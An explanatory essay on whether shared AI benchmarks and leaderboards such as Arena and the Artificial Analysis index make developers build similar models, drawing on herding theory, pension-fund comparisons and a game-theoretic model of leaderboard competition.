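# Whether shared evaluations make AI developers build similar models

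## Shared tests and the ways in which models can be alike

Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The companies that build them compete on many of the same public tests, and customers, investors and journalists follow the results. A shared evaluation is a test, or set of tests, that outsiders use to judge many developers publicly. If every developer tries to do well on the same tests, their models may end up with the same strengths, and perhaps the same faults.

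On 9 September 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 the same score, 53, on its Intelligence Index, which averages a range of tests. They also tied at 62 on its index of coding agents, which are models that write and run software with little supervision. But Astra completed 59% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, while Fable completed 52%. Astra also reached its score with about a third as many tokens (word fragments) per task, 27,000 against 78,000, and at less than half the cost. Whether the two models are alike therefore depends on what one compares. Whether the shared index contributed to any likeness is a separate question, and no study has yet shown that AI evaluations cause developers' models to converge.

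### Leaderboards, pass marks and peer-relative tests

A leaderboard publicly ranks models by score or by head-to-head votes, and it rewards developers for their rank. On Arena, also known as LM Arena, visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. By 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) had counted 9,241,799 votes on 427 models. The top fifteen all came from Google, Meta and Anthropic, and they were within 34 rating points of one another. On the usual Elo scale, a 34-point lead means winning about 55 votes in 100, so voters only slightly prefer the first-place model to the fifteenth.

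Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index ranks models by score. The current version, v5, is a weighted average of nine tests. The last column below shows the leader on each test when v5 launched on 27 October (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

| Test | Weight | Task | Leader at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | Office projects lasting several weeks, with thousands of source files | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
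| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Workflows across simulated business apps | Gemini 4 Argon |
| GDP.pdf | 5% | Questions about long professional documents | Muse Wonder Full |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Changes to real software projects | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Command-line tasks | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Scientific research tasks at the command line | GPT-6 Astra |
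| CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | Research-level physics questions | GPT-6 Astra |
| AA-Omniscience | 15% | Factual recall, with credit for not making things up | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | Very hard exam questions, half reasoning and half knowledge | Claude Opus 5.5 |

The rankings change quickly. A day after the launch, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first overall and led four of the nine tests, though not in coding or office work, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Three weeks later, Google's next model, Neon, scored one point more than Carbon but ranked third, behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Artificial Analysis also runs tests outside the index, including evaluations of legal drafting, health advice and performance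 in sixteen languages. Arena keeps separate leaderboards for categories including web development, search, images and video.

Ranking high mostly brings a developer reputation and customers. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reports that in early September 2026 Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, posted "gemini who?" after a new Meta model passed all of Google's on the Intelligence Index. Google's best model ranked tenth at the time.

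Some evidence suggests that a few groups produce the tests used for many developers' models. *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez, 2025) compares 418 models released up to February 2025 with 134 openly documented benchmarks, or standard tests. More than 150 organisations had released a model by 2024, while three countries accounted for 83% of benchmark output. The 83% figure is approximate because the researchers used a language model to infer each test author's institution. Concentrated authorship also doesn't show how hard developers try to improve their scores on the tests.

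A pass mark, by contrast, is fixed, so a developer gains nothing by scoring well above it, and its rivals' results don't affect whether it passes. Australia's yearly test of pension funds, which can close a failing fund to new members, works in roughly this way.

AI's pass marks are weaker, and many of them are thresholds to stay below. Several developers have published safety frameworks that set out levels of dangerous capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and the precautions each level requires. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. Each company sets its own thresholds and does much of the grading itself, so these thresholds are less of a common target than a leaderboard is.

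Few pass marks in AI testing carry a legal penalty. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce severe risks, but the accompanying code of practice lets each signatory define its own risk tiers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows fines against large developers that break their own published frameworks. Neither law sets a score that models must reach. China comes closer to doing so. Its technical standard for generative AI services sets a minimum of 90% acceptable answers in a sample, and providers must go through a security assessment before they offer a chatbot to the public.

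In a peer-relative test, the pass mark depends on the test-takers' average score. Chile and Colombia have judged pension managers this way. Suppose four developers score 50, 54, 56 and 80, and anyone more than 8 points below the average fails. The average is 60, so the pass mark is 52 and the developer with 50 fails. If the strongest developer had scored 60 instead of 80, the pass mark would have been 47 and the same 50 would have passed. The obvious way to avoid failing such a test is to do what the others do, since a score that rises and falls with the average can't drop far below it. On a leaderboard, by contrast, a perfect copy of the leader can at best tie for first place.

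No prominent AI test penalizes models for scoring below average, but some use a standard that changes as other models improve. Arena's ratings come entirely from comparisons between models. AA-Briefcase scores come partly from such comparisons, although Artificial Analysis freezes the score it uses in the index when it adds a model, so later models can't lower it. For the physics test, Artificial Analysis started with 70 questions and removed the 30 that seven leading models had solved on all five attempts, so what counts as a hard question there depends on what leading models can already do.

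### Five things "similar" can mean

Performance convergence is a narrowing of the gaps in overall score between developers. Most headlines about models catching up with one another are about this kind of convergence. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from the Stanford University institute HAI, reported that the gaps among the top models narrowed over 2025 and that the gap between American and Chinese models almost disappeared.

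How close two scores are depends partly on the test, though. At the end of September, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon both scored 53, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Four weeks later, on the rebuilt index, the same models at the same settings scored 57 and 50. The rebuild also widened the gap between the leader and the best open-weights model (one whose parameters anyone can download now or soon) from 3 points to 12.

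Scores can also be close together because a test is saturated. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer reliably separate the top models and their scores approach the highest level yet observed. For each of 60 benchmarks, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the expected measurement error. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is that ratio. The index is 0.37 when the gap equals the error and rises to 0.96 when the gap is a fifth of the error.

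The researchers classed nearly half of the benchmarks as saturated. That fraction depends on a judgement call, because they treated a test of n questions as if it had only √n, which enlarges the estimated error. When they used the full n, the benchmarks kept much the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same one of five saturation grades. Saturation is still a real problem, and Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a well-known science test, from its index in September because of it.

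A model's capability profile is what it is relatively good and bad at, regardless of its overall performance. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) separates profile from overall performance because developers can reach the same overall performance while keeping different strengths. The percentages below are from the October launch of the rebuilt index.

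| Skill and test | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (FrontierCode 2.0) | 46 | 42 | +4 |
| Science (Terminal-Bench-Science) | 59 | 63 | −4 |
| Exam questions (HLE-Diamond) | 68 | 64 | +4 |
| Average of the three | 57.7 | 56.3 | +1.3 |

Each model leads the other by four points on one test, but their scores on the full index are nearly the same, at 58 and 57. The gap on the science test may be partly luck, since the test has only 70 tasks and four points amount to about three of them. The gap on the exam is more reliable because the exam has 1,000 questions. It comes from the knowledge half, where Opus got 58% and Astra 50%, while both got 78% on reasoning.

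Uneven profiles are also common further down the ranking. In *AA Intelligence Index*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which scored 26.0 overall, with 40.6 for knowledge work and 13.0 for science. Part of that gap will reflect how hard the science tests are for all models, so a profile is most informative when compared with those of other models.

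Raman and colleagues use cosine similarity to measure how alike two models' profiles are. They treat each model's scores as a vector with one coordinate per skill. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when the scores are in the same proportions, whatever their level. On raw test scores, this measure distinguishes poorly between profiles. The two columns above give 0.998, but even an invented pair with opposite strengths, one scoring 80, 60 and 40 and the other 40, 60 and 80, gives 0.86, because all the scores are positive. A figure near 1 is therefore weak evidence that two models are alike, unless one first adjusts for what is typical of models in general.

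Two models can match in score and in profile and still get different questions wrong. If each misses 20 questions out of 100, they may miss the same 20 or have no mistake in common. When both miss a question, they may also give different wrong answers, and error agreement is how often they give the same one. It matters to anyone who uses one model to check another, because the check catches only the mistakes that the checking model doesn't share.

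Many requests have no right answer, and models' responses to them can be alike in wording and ideas. For example, two models asked for the opening of a story may both write about a lighthouse keeper with a secret. Neither has made an error, so a test of accuracy would not detect the similarity.

Developers can also be alike in their methods or strategy, such as what data they train on, which techniques they use, and whether they put coding ahead of everything else. This kind of similarity is the hardest for outsiders to observe. A shared evaluation would affect it more directly than the other kinds, because a developer responds to a test by changing what it works on, and any change in the model comes later.

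Monoculture means that nominally separate models behave so alike that they offer little variety. Raman and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for similar capability profiles. A crowded leaderboard alone does not establish monoculture in either sense.

### Herding, tracking error and correlated failure

Herding means moving toward what others do because they do it, or because one is judged against them. Two fund managers who buy the same shares after reading the same company accounts have not herded, and neither have two AI developers who independently decide that coding tools will sell. Herding is hard to prove from similarity alone, because independent decisions can produce results that look identical.

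In finance, a benchmark is a reference portfolio, such as a stock-market index. Tracking error is a standard measure of how closely a fund follows its benchmark. It is the standard deviation of the difference between the fund's return and the benchmark's, usually stated per year. Here are the returns of two invented funds over four years, in per cent.

| Year | Benchmark | Fund A | A minus benchmark | Fund B | B minus benchmark |
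|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 9 | +3 | 5 | −1 |
| 2 | 10 | 9 | −1 | 9 | −1 |
| 3 | −4 | −5 | −1 | −5 | −1 |
| 4 | 8 | 7 | −1 | 7 | −1 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 0 | 4 | −1 |

Fund A's differences average zero. Their squares are 9, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 12. Dividing by one less than the number of years gives 4, and the square root is 2, so Fund A has a tracking error of 2 percentage points. Fund B loses to the benchmark by the same amount every year, so its tracking error is zero. Tracking error therefore measures how closely a fund follows its benchmark, not how well it performs. A manager who fears falling behind can reduce tracking error by benchmark hugging, or holding a portfolio close to the benchmark.

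Models have correlated failures when they fail on the same cases more often than they would if their failures were independent. If two models each fail on 10% of cases and their failures are independent, they fail together on 1% of cases. If they instead fail together on 5%, adding the second model gives much less protection than its 10% failure rate suggests.

The 1% is not always the right comparison, because some cases are harder for every model. If half the cases are easy, with a failure rate of 2%, and half are hard, with a rate of 18%, each model still fails on 10% overall, but two models with nothing else in common fail together on 1.64%. Researchers therefore need to compare the agreement they observe with a null model, which is an assumption about how often independent models would agree. If the null model ignores difficulty, they will find correlated failure almost everywhere.

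### Why pension funds are a useful comparison

A study of whether a shared test makes competitors alike would ideally have many competitors, one public test with known consequences, and a record of each competitor's choices. Pension systems can come close to this. Many managers invest for the same purpose under the same rules, a regulator publishes the test and the date it takes effect, and the managers have to report their holdings. Researchers can compare portfolios before and after a rule changes to see whether managers moved toward the benchmark or toward one another, which they could not tell from returns alone.

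An AI developer's nearest equivalent to a portfolio is its mix of training data, methods and spending. Companies keep most of this secret, but outsiders can ask every finished model the same questions and compare the answers.

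## The view that shared tests make developers alike

People who hold this view think that public tests shape a developer's plans long before it has a finished model to test. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, starts from the premise that leaderboard results lead directly to investment, market position and attention from regulators. Every developer sees the same results and wants the same rewards. If developers also have similar hardware and read the same published research, the most profitable next project will often be the same for all of them. This can happen without anyone cheating or thinking of themselves as following the crowd.

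### Why developers work on what tests measure

An index gives some improvements more weight than others, and the weights are the same for every developer. The coding test FrontierCode 2.0 makes up 15% of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, so a developer that gains 10 points on the test gains 1.5 points on the index. That is more than the gap between Google's Carbon and Neon models in November. A 10-point gain on AutomationBench-AA, which has a weight of 5%, adds only half a point. Making a model better at explaining Brazilian tax law would add little or nothing.

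Companies seem willing to pay for high scores. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites reports that companies spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get top results on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles meant to test abstract reasoning. That is a small sum for a large developer, and training probably costs more.

Developers do much of the work of raising benchmark scores in post-training, when they take a model that has already learned from a huge body of general text and train it further on selected examples and practice tasks. *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) describes a cycle in which someone publishes a benchmark on which models do much worse than people, developers collect similar examples and build practice environments around similar tasks, and scores rise quickly. According to the paper, post-training now uses about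 as much data as the whole initial training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. If several developers go through this cycle for the same benchmark, their models will have been trained on very similar tasks. But the paper's argument is about the industry in general, and no one outside the companies can compare their training data.

### Why a visible weakness attracts investment

A model can drop on a leaderboard without getting worse, because its rivals improve. Suppose a developer leads in creative writing and trails badly in mathematics. Separate rankings for the two skills make the weakness public, and customers who need mathematics go elsewhere. Getting from poor to decent by known methods is also usually easier than extending a lead. So the developer works on mathematics, while a rival with the opposite strengths works on writing. Wohnig and colleagues, who want a single leaderboard for every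 major kind of task, count this as an advantage because developers would see at once which gaps remained and which benchmarks to aim for next.

Raman and colleagues found a pattern of this kind on Arena. They studied 106 occasions on which one of 12 developers replaced its best model, using ratings in eight categories such as coding and creative writing. For every additional 10 points by which the old model trailed the best rival in a category, the new one improved by an additional 4.8 points. Luck could explain some of this, because an unluckily low rating for the old model exaggerates both its gap and its successor's improvement. The researchers estimated this effect by splitting a sample of Arena's votes in half at random, and found that it accounted for only about 1 point of improvement per 10 points of gap.

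This pattern can occur without convergence, though, because the calculation compares a developer's gap in each category with its own usual gap there. A developer that normally trails by 30 points in mathematics could fall 40 points behind, return to 30 and stay there, and it would still fit the pattern. Raman and colleagues also say that their data do not show evaluation to be the cause. Even without a leaderboard, a developer has reason to fix its model's coding, since its users will complain.

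### Why it is safer to fail in company

A third argument comes from economics. David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein argued in *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990) that a manager might copy another manager's investment against their own better judgement because a manager who fails alone loses more reputation than one who fails along with everyone else.

In their model, some managers are able and others are not, and nobody, including the managers, knows which are which. Able managers receive useful information about an investment, while the others receive noise that they can't tell apart from information. The crucial assumption is that able managers tend to make the same mistakes because they are looking at the same facts. When an unforeseeable event ruins a sensible investment, they all fail. The others make mistakes independently. An observer can therefore attribute a shared failure to bad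 luck that affects able managers too, but a manager who fails alone is more likely to have been acting on noise.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose half of all managers are able. Able managers all receive the same signal about whether an investment will pay, and it is right 80% of the time. The other managers receive signals that are no more accurate than a coin toss. If two managers each act on their own signal, an observer who knows these figures will judge each of them as follows.

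| How the manager did | Chance that the manager is able |
|---|---|
| Right, along with the other | 65% |
| Right alone | 53% |
| Wrong, along with the other | 46% |
| Wrong alone | 13% |

Suppose the first manager has invested, and the second has an unfavourable signal. The two signals cancel out, so the investment is as likely to succeed as to fail. If the second manager also invests, observers will put that manager's chance of being able at 65% if the investment succeeds and 46% if it fails, an average of 55.5%. If the second manager stays out, the figures are 13% if it succeeds and 53% if it fails, an average of 33%. A second manager who cares about reputation will therefore ignore the signal and invest. If able managers made their mistakes independently, observers would put a wrong manager's chance of being able at 29% whether or not the other manager was also wrong, and there would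 be no reason to copy.

The head of an AI laboratory may face a similar choice. If they spend a year on an unusual design and it disappoints, a public leaderboard will show their low score beside the scores of rivals who used the standard recipe, which adds to the pressure to conform. If they use the standard recipe and the whole industry stalls, few people will blame them in particular.

This inference comes from a theory about managers in general, and nobody has measured whether AI research leaders lose standing in this way. The simplified version also leaves out the prize for coming first that a leaderboard offers. A large enough prize can make an unusual bet worthwhile, particularly for a developer that expects to lose with conventional methods.

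### Copying the winner and dropping untested work

Leaderboards also help people decide whose methods to copy. The standard example is ImageNet, a competition in recognising objects in photographs. In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto had an error rate of about 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Within two years almost all entrants used the same kind of network. Cebrian and colleagues cite ImageNet as a case where one widely used test steered the choice of architecture, the basic design of a network.

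The entrants' methods did become more alike, and the public ranking surely sped that up. But they switched because the new networks worked much better, and news of them would have spread eventually without a competition. Copying is also harder now that leading developers publish less about how they build their models. A rival can see that a model has become much better at coding without knowing what caused the improvement.

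Shared tests can also lead developers to neglect the same untested skills. Truong and colleagues prove a version of this for a developer that cares only about its score. If the evaluator tests a fixed, published set of tasks that omits some of what society needs, no scoring rule can give the developer a reason to work on the omitted tasks. Working on an untested skill takes time away from tested ones. The developer's highest-scoring model may still do well on untested tasks because skills overlap, but only as a side effect.

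The supporters' case is strongest here, because developers who drop the same work end up with models that have the same weaknesses. A customer choosing among five such models cannot avoid those weaknesses by switching. But developers also care about paying customers, who notice some failures that tests miss. The proof therefore describes a limit that developers may approach to different degrees, depending on how closely their income and funding are tied to scores.

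### Evidence that developers build to tests

The best-documented case involves Meta's Llama 4 models and Arena, then called Chatbot Arena. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) sampled contests on the site from January to March 2025 and identified 27 unreleased models from Meta and 10 from Google. They found another 16 from Meta on Arena's separate vision leaderboard. Developers could test many versions privately and release the one voters liked best, while the other scores stayed unpublished.

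Choosing the best of several scores gives a developer an advantage even if all the versions are equally good, because some will score higher by chance. To show this, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The researchers then entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

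The size of the advantage is in dispute. Singh and colleagues simulated it and gave two estimates, about 100 points from testing 10 versions and, elsewhere in the paper, about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that these figures depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differed. It estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes came in. It also pointed out that the difference between the two identical copies' scores was within the margin of error. LMArena said any developer could test privately, under a policy public since March 2024, and promised to label scores as provisional when a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel.

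Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, so they had a stake in the matter, as did the organisers. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, thought the organisers' first replies missed the main point, that developers could enter dozens of models and quietly withdraw all but the best.

Both sides agree that private testing helps developers find their best models, and the organisers defended it for that reason. This matters more for convergence than the exact number of points. If they are right, Arena's voters influence which version of a model a developer releases, and every developer that tests this way is consulting the same voters.

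Developers may also train on what those voters ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed questions marked by an AI, so the result is not certain to hold for human votes. The result also doesn't show that any company trained its models this way.

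Meta went further than picking a favourite and entered a version of Llama 4 customised to appeal to human voters, according to a statement from Arena's organisers that Willison (2025) reproduced that April. The organisers said Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and they then added the publicly released version separately. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, has since said that the team used different models for different benchmarks and that the results "were fudged a little bit".

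Developers usually build to tests in less blatant ways. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), by Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt, distinguishes training on a test's own questions from training on the test task, which is like working through past exam papers and breaks no rules. For instance, a developer might add many multiple-choice questions to the training data because a popular benchmark uses that format.

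To see how much this matters, the researchers compared older and newer models on two well-known tests, one of general knowledge and one of school mathematics. The newer models did better than older ones trained with the same amount of computing. After all the models received the same extra training on relevant tasks, the newer models' advantage largely vanished. Much of the apparent progress therefore came from better preparation for that kind of test. The study covers models released up to 2024, so it doesn't show how much of the far larger progress since then has the same source.

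*Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) explains why developers find it hard to stop training for benchmarks. The paper assumes that each developer has a model of a given underlying quality and can pay for extra training that raises its score on one benchmark. The reward depends only on rank. Suppose first place is worth 10 and second place 4. If the second-placed developer can overtake the leader for less than 6, it will, which gives the former leader a reason to respond. Chen and colleagues prove that no stable outcome exists when overtaking costs less than the gain in reward at any point in the ranking.

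A model can overtake another with very little extra training. The researchers trained five sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, on a test of identifying what a pronoun refers to. They estimated that 18 extra training steps, using eight examples each, would be enough for one model to pass the next. If the evaluator first gave every model 3,000 steps of the same training, the estimate rose to 384,668 extra steps. The larger figure is extrapolated from fitted curves, but the difference is so great that its exact value hardly matters.

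Developers are most tempted to train for a leaderboard when the top scores are close together, because a small gain then moves them up the ranking. Convergence in performance could therefore reinforce itself by encouraging more training for the same tests.

### How concentrated the tests are

All of this would push developers in the same direction only if they cared about the same tests. Historically, AI researchers have relied on rather few. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) tracked researchers' use of datasets from 2015 to 2020 and found that work in many research areas became concentrated on fewer datasets. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all use.

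Bernard Koch and David Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, trace the field's use of shared tests to the funding cuts of the 1980s. The US government then began to pay for measurable progress on set tasks, and researchers came to judge work by its accuracy on a common dataset. Koch and Peterson credit this system with fast progress, since newcomers could see what counted as a contribution. They also blame it for drawing researchers toward ever larger deep-learning models and away from other lines of work. They call a field with one dominant approach to research an "epistemic monoculture." Their account is the broadest historical evidence for this view, but it concerns similar methods, and models built by similar methods may still behave differently.

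Influence over today's benchmarks is concentrated too. Cebrian and colleagues scored each benchmark by its citations and by the number of programmers who had bookmarked its code, then divided the score among the institutions that made it. Three institutions held nearly half of the total. The top one had about 31%, while the most prolific model developer had produced only about 17% of the models. These figures measure how much attention benchmarks receive, not which ones developers try to do well on.

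The evidence from developers' own reports is more mixed. Akhtar and colleagues found 190 different benchmarks in 61 reports and other documents that large developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. With that many to choose from, a developer can emphasise the tests that suit its model. A few benchmarks may still have appeared in most of the documents, which would have given developers a common target, but the total doesn't show whether this happened. New tests also keep appearing. In a simulation by Cebrian and colleagues, a single benchmark became dominant when almost no new ones were introduced, but even a slow supply of new ones prevented this.

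### Why building to a test need not make developers alike

There is good evidence that developers respond to tests, but much weaker evidence that this makes them alike, because two developers can reach the same score in different ways.

On an invented index that averages coding and science, developer A scores 60 in coding and 40 in science, and developer B scores 40 and 60, so both average 50. Both then try to raise their average to 60. Each could improve its weaker subject until both developers score 60 in coding and science. But A could instead reach 75 in coding and 45 in science while B does the reverse. Their averages would still be equal, but the gap between them in each subject would have grown from 20 points to 30. The outcome depends on where each developer finds gains easiest to make, and the formal model of Raman and colleagues allows for both outcomes.

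Chen and colleagues' model includes only one benchmark and one kind of effort, so it can't show which of these outcomes to expect. The Llama 4 case is evidence against this view. Meta used a special version for the leaderboard and released a different one, so the pressure to please Arena's voters didn't fully shape the model that people could download.

Supporters of the view can reply that the ways to do well on a benchmark are less varied than the example suggests. Developers will probably collect similar examples and build similar practice tasks, and models trained on similar material may pick up the same habits. This is plausible, but it predicts that models will become more alike mainly on the kinds of task a popular test covers, starting after the test becomes popular. The training experiment by Singh and colleagues hints slightly at this pattern, since Arena data helped a great deal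 on an Arena-like test and little on other tasks. However, they trained models from a single starting point, so the experiment can't show whether models from different developers would have grown more alike.

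## The view that rivals stay different under a shared test

Under a shared test, every developer earns the same reward for the same improvement, but the improvement may be much harder for one developer than for another. A company that sells a coding assistant sees every day where its model fails at coding, while a company that owns a video site has plenty of video to train on. If each works mostly on what it can improve easily, they can compete for the same ranking for years and keep different strengths. Raman and colleagues turn this argument into a mathematical model and look for the patterns it predicts in two and a half years of Arena ratings.

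### A leaderboard as a game

In the model, each developer decides how much to invest in each of several skills, such as coding and mathematics. A production function, which can differ between developers, describes how much capability the investment buys. Evaluators then compare every pair of models on every skill. Each developer chooses its investments to maximise

average over rivals of [ sum over skills of weight × σ(own capability − rival's capability) ] − c(total investment)

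The weights are the same for everyone and add up to 1. The function σ converts a lead in capability into a probability of winning, and c is the cost. The first part of the formula is therefore the developer's weighted win rate. Raman and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of investments where no developer would gain by changing only its own. They again measure similarity by the cosine, this time between the developers' capability vectors, and it is 0 when two developers have no skill in common.

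If all developers have the same production function, there is an equilibrium in which they all invest identically and the similarity between any two of them is 1. If their production functions differ by at most ε, the similarity falls short of 1 by at most an amount proportional to ε². Halving ε therefore cuts the largest possible shortfall to a quarter. This bound requires a stable equilibrium, in which a small change in one developer's circumstances does not greatly change what everyone invests.

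In the other direction, Raman and colleagues prove that if developers' marginal costs differ by some minimum at every relevant level of capability, their capabilities must differ by a minimum too. Marginal cost is what a developer would pay to become slightly better at a skill. At equilibrium, each developer has improved every skill it invests in until the next small gain would cost as much as it earns. If two developers had the same capabilities and faced the same rivals, the next gain would earn them the same amount but cost them different amounts, so at least one would want to change its investments. The difference in capabilities may just mean that one developer is better at everything. Their profiles have to differ only if the difference is too big for the gap in overall level to explain.

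### Two developers who specialise

The paper's example has two developers, A and B, and two equally weighted skills, here called coding and writing. A developer that invests x in a skill gets a capability equal to its productivity in that skill × ln(1 + x). A has a productivity of 1 in coding and 1/4 in writing, and B has the reverse. Each unit of investment costs 1/18, and σ is the logistic function used in Elo ratings.

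At equilibrium, A invests 1 in coding and nothing in writing, while B does the opposite. A's capability in coding is ln 2, or about 0.69, and B's is zero, so A wins two thirds of the coding comparisons. It wins one third of the writing comparisons, and half overall. A has no reason to change its investment in either skill.

| For developer A | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the skill | 1/2 | 1/2 |
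| Extra chance of winning per unit of capability | 2/9 | 2/9 |
| Extra capability per unit of investment | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Gain per unit of investment (the three multiplied) | 1/18 | 1/36 |
| Cost per unit of investment | 1/18 | 1/18 |

For A, the return on more coding would only just equal its cost, and the return on writing would be half its cost. The same holds for B with the skills swapped. The similarity between the two developers is therefore zero, even though they face the same test with the same weights.

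A productivity of 1/4 is a severe handicap, however. Solving the same equations for milder ones gives the following.

| Productivity in the weaker skill (stronger skill = 1) | Investment in the stronger skill | Investment in the weaker skill | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 1.23 | 1.01 | 0.97 |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 0.6 | 1.06 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 or less | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

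A handicap of 10% barely affects the similarity, and complete specialisation requires a developer to be at most half as productive in its weaker skill. So the argument depends on how much real developers differ, which nobody outside the companies knows. The table also shows that identical developers invest 2.5 units each and specialists only 1, although in both cases each developer wins half the comparisons.

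### Very different developers who end up alike

Raman and colleagues also give an example that works against the view. It again has two developers and two skills, but now there are two kinds of investment, each of which raises both skills to some extent. These could be, for instance, buying better data and running more practice tasks. The second skill carries 65% of the weight.

Practice tasks are by far the best way for the first developer to raise the second skill, while the other developer gains most from data. Each spends its whole budget on its own best method. Their models' capabilities are (0.022, 0.326) and (0.021, 0.292), which gives a similarity of 0.99999, so the models have nearly the same profile despite the developers' opposite research programmes.

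The similarity depends heavily on the test's weights. If the test weighted the two skills equally, the same developers would spread their investments more, and the similarity would be about 0.89. In the model, a shared test can therefore make developers more alike even when they have little in common, and outsiders can't infer how similar developers' profiles are from how similar their methods are.

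### Why scores can converge while strengths differ

In the second part of the model, developers invest repeatedly, and each round adds to what they have already built. Returns diminish, so the leader in a skill gains less and less from further work, while a developer that trails may still have easy improvements available. Raman and colleagues give conditions under which every trailing developer improves in each round by at least a fixed fraction of its gap with the leader. If the fraction is a fifth, a developer 50 points behind improves by at least 10 points. The leader also improves, but by smaller and smaller amounts, and in the long run the gaps shrink to zero.

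The paper presents this as a way for performance to converge while developers keep distinct strengths, which can happen for a limited period. But the result applies to each skill separately, so if its conditions kept holding, all developers would eventually be equal in every skill and have the same profile. Differences last only if some developers run out of easy improvements in their weak skills before they catch up.

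### What the Arena ratings show

The data cover 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. Raman and colleagues used the eight categories that Arena had rated consistently since 2024: coding, mathematics, hard prompts, instruction following, creative writing, longer queries, multi-turn conversations, and English. At each date they took every developer's highest-rated model and removed the developer's overall level and the typical level of each category. For example, if developers average 1,400 in mathematics and one developer is usually 20 points above average, its expected mathematics score is 1,420. If it scores 1,435, the extra 15 points are a relative strength in mathematics.

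The average similarity between two developers' remaining scores was −0.048. This is close to the −0.051 the researchers got from a null model, in which they shuffled the scores among developers within each category. They conclude there is little evidence of a profile common to all developers.

That comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method nearly fixes the average similarity in advance. Subtracting the typical level from each category makes the developers' scores in that category add up to zero, so they can't all come out strong in the same one. For 20 developers with equally pronounced profiles, the average similarity has to be −1/19, or about −0.053, even if half of them are copies of each other. If every developer shifted its efforts toward coding, the typical level for coding would rise, and subtracting it would remove the shift from the comparison.

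Individual pairs are more informative. Raman and colleagues found four visible groups, each of which also includes other developers.

| Developers | Relatively strong in | Relatively weak in |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic | Instruction following, longer queries | English |
| Google, Meta | Creative writing, conversations of several turns | Coding, mathematics |
| IBM, Microsoft | Mathematics | Creative writing, conversations of several turns |
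| Nvidia, Amazon | English, coding | Creative writing |

Google and OpenAI have competed on Arena throughout and fall into different groups, which gives some support to the view that rivals stay different. But a customer who switches from OpenAI to Anthropic gets less change than one who switches to Google.

Some of these strengths last. Of 104 combinations of developer and category, 29 stayed on the same side of zero in every quarter, while the other 75 changed sign at least once. Anthropic, for example, was always relatively weak in English, and Cohere was always relatively strong in creative writing. The paper doesn't estimate how many combinations would stay on one side by chance. If each quarter were an independent coin toss, the expected number over eleven quarters would be about 0.1. Quarters are not independent, though, because a developer's best model may stay the same for several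 of them. But even with only five independent tosses, the expected number would be 6.5, so chance is unlikely to explain all 29.

Specialisation, measured by the size of the differences between developers, first rose and then fell, both for the 14 developers present in every quarter and for the full set. Developers have therefore kept some of their relative strengths, but those strengths have recently been shrinking. Of the findings, this one fits least well with the idea that rivals stay different.

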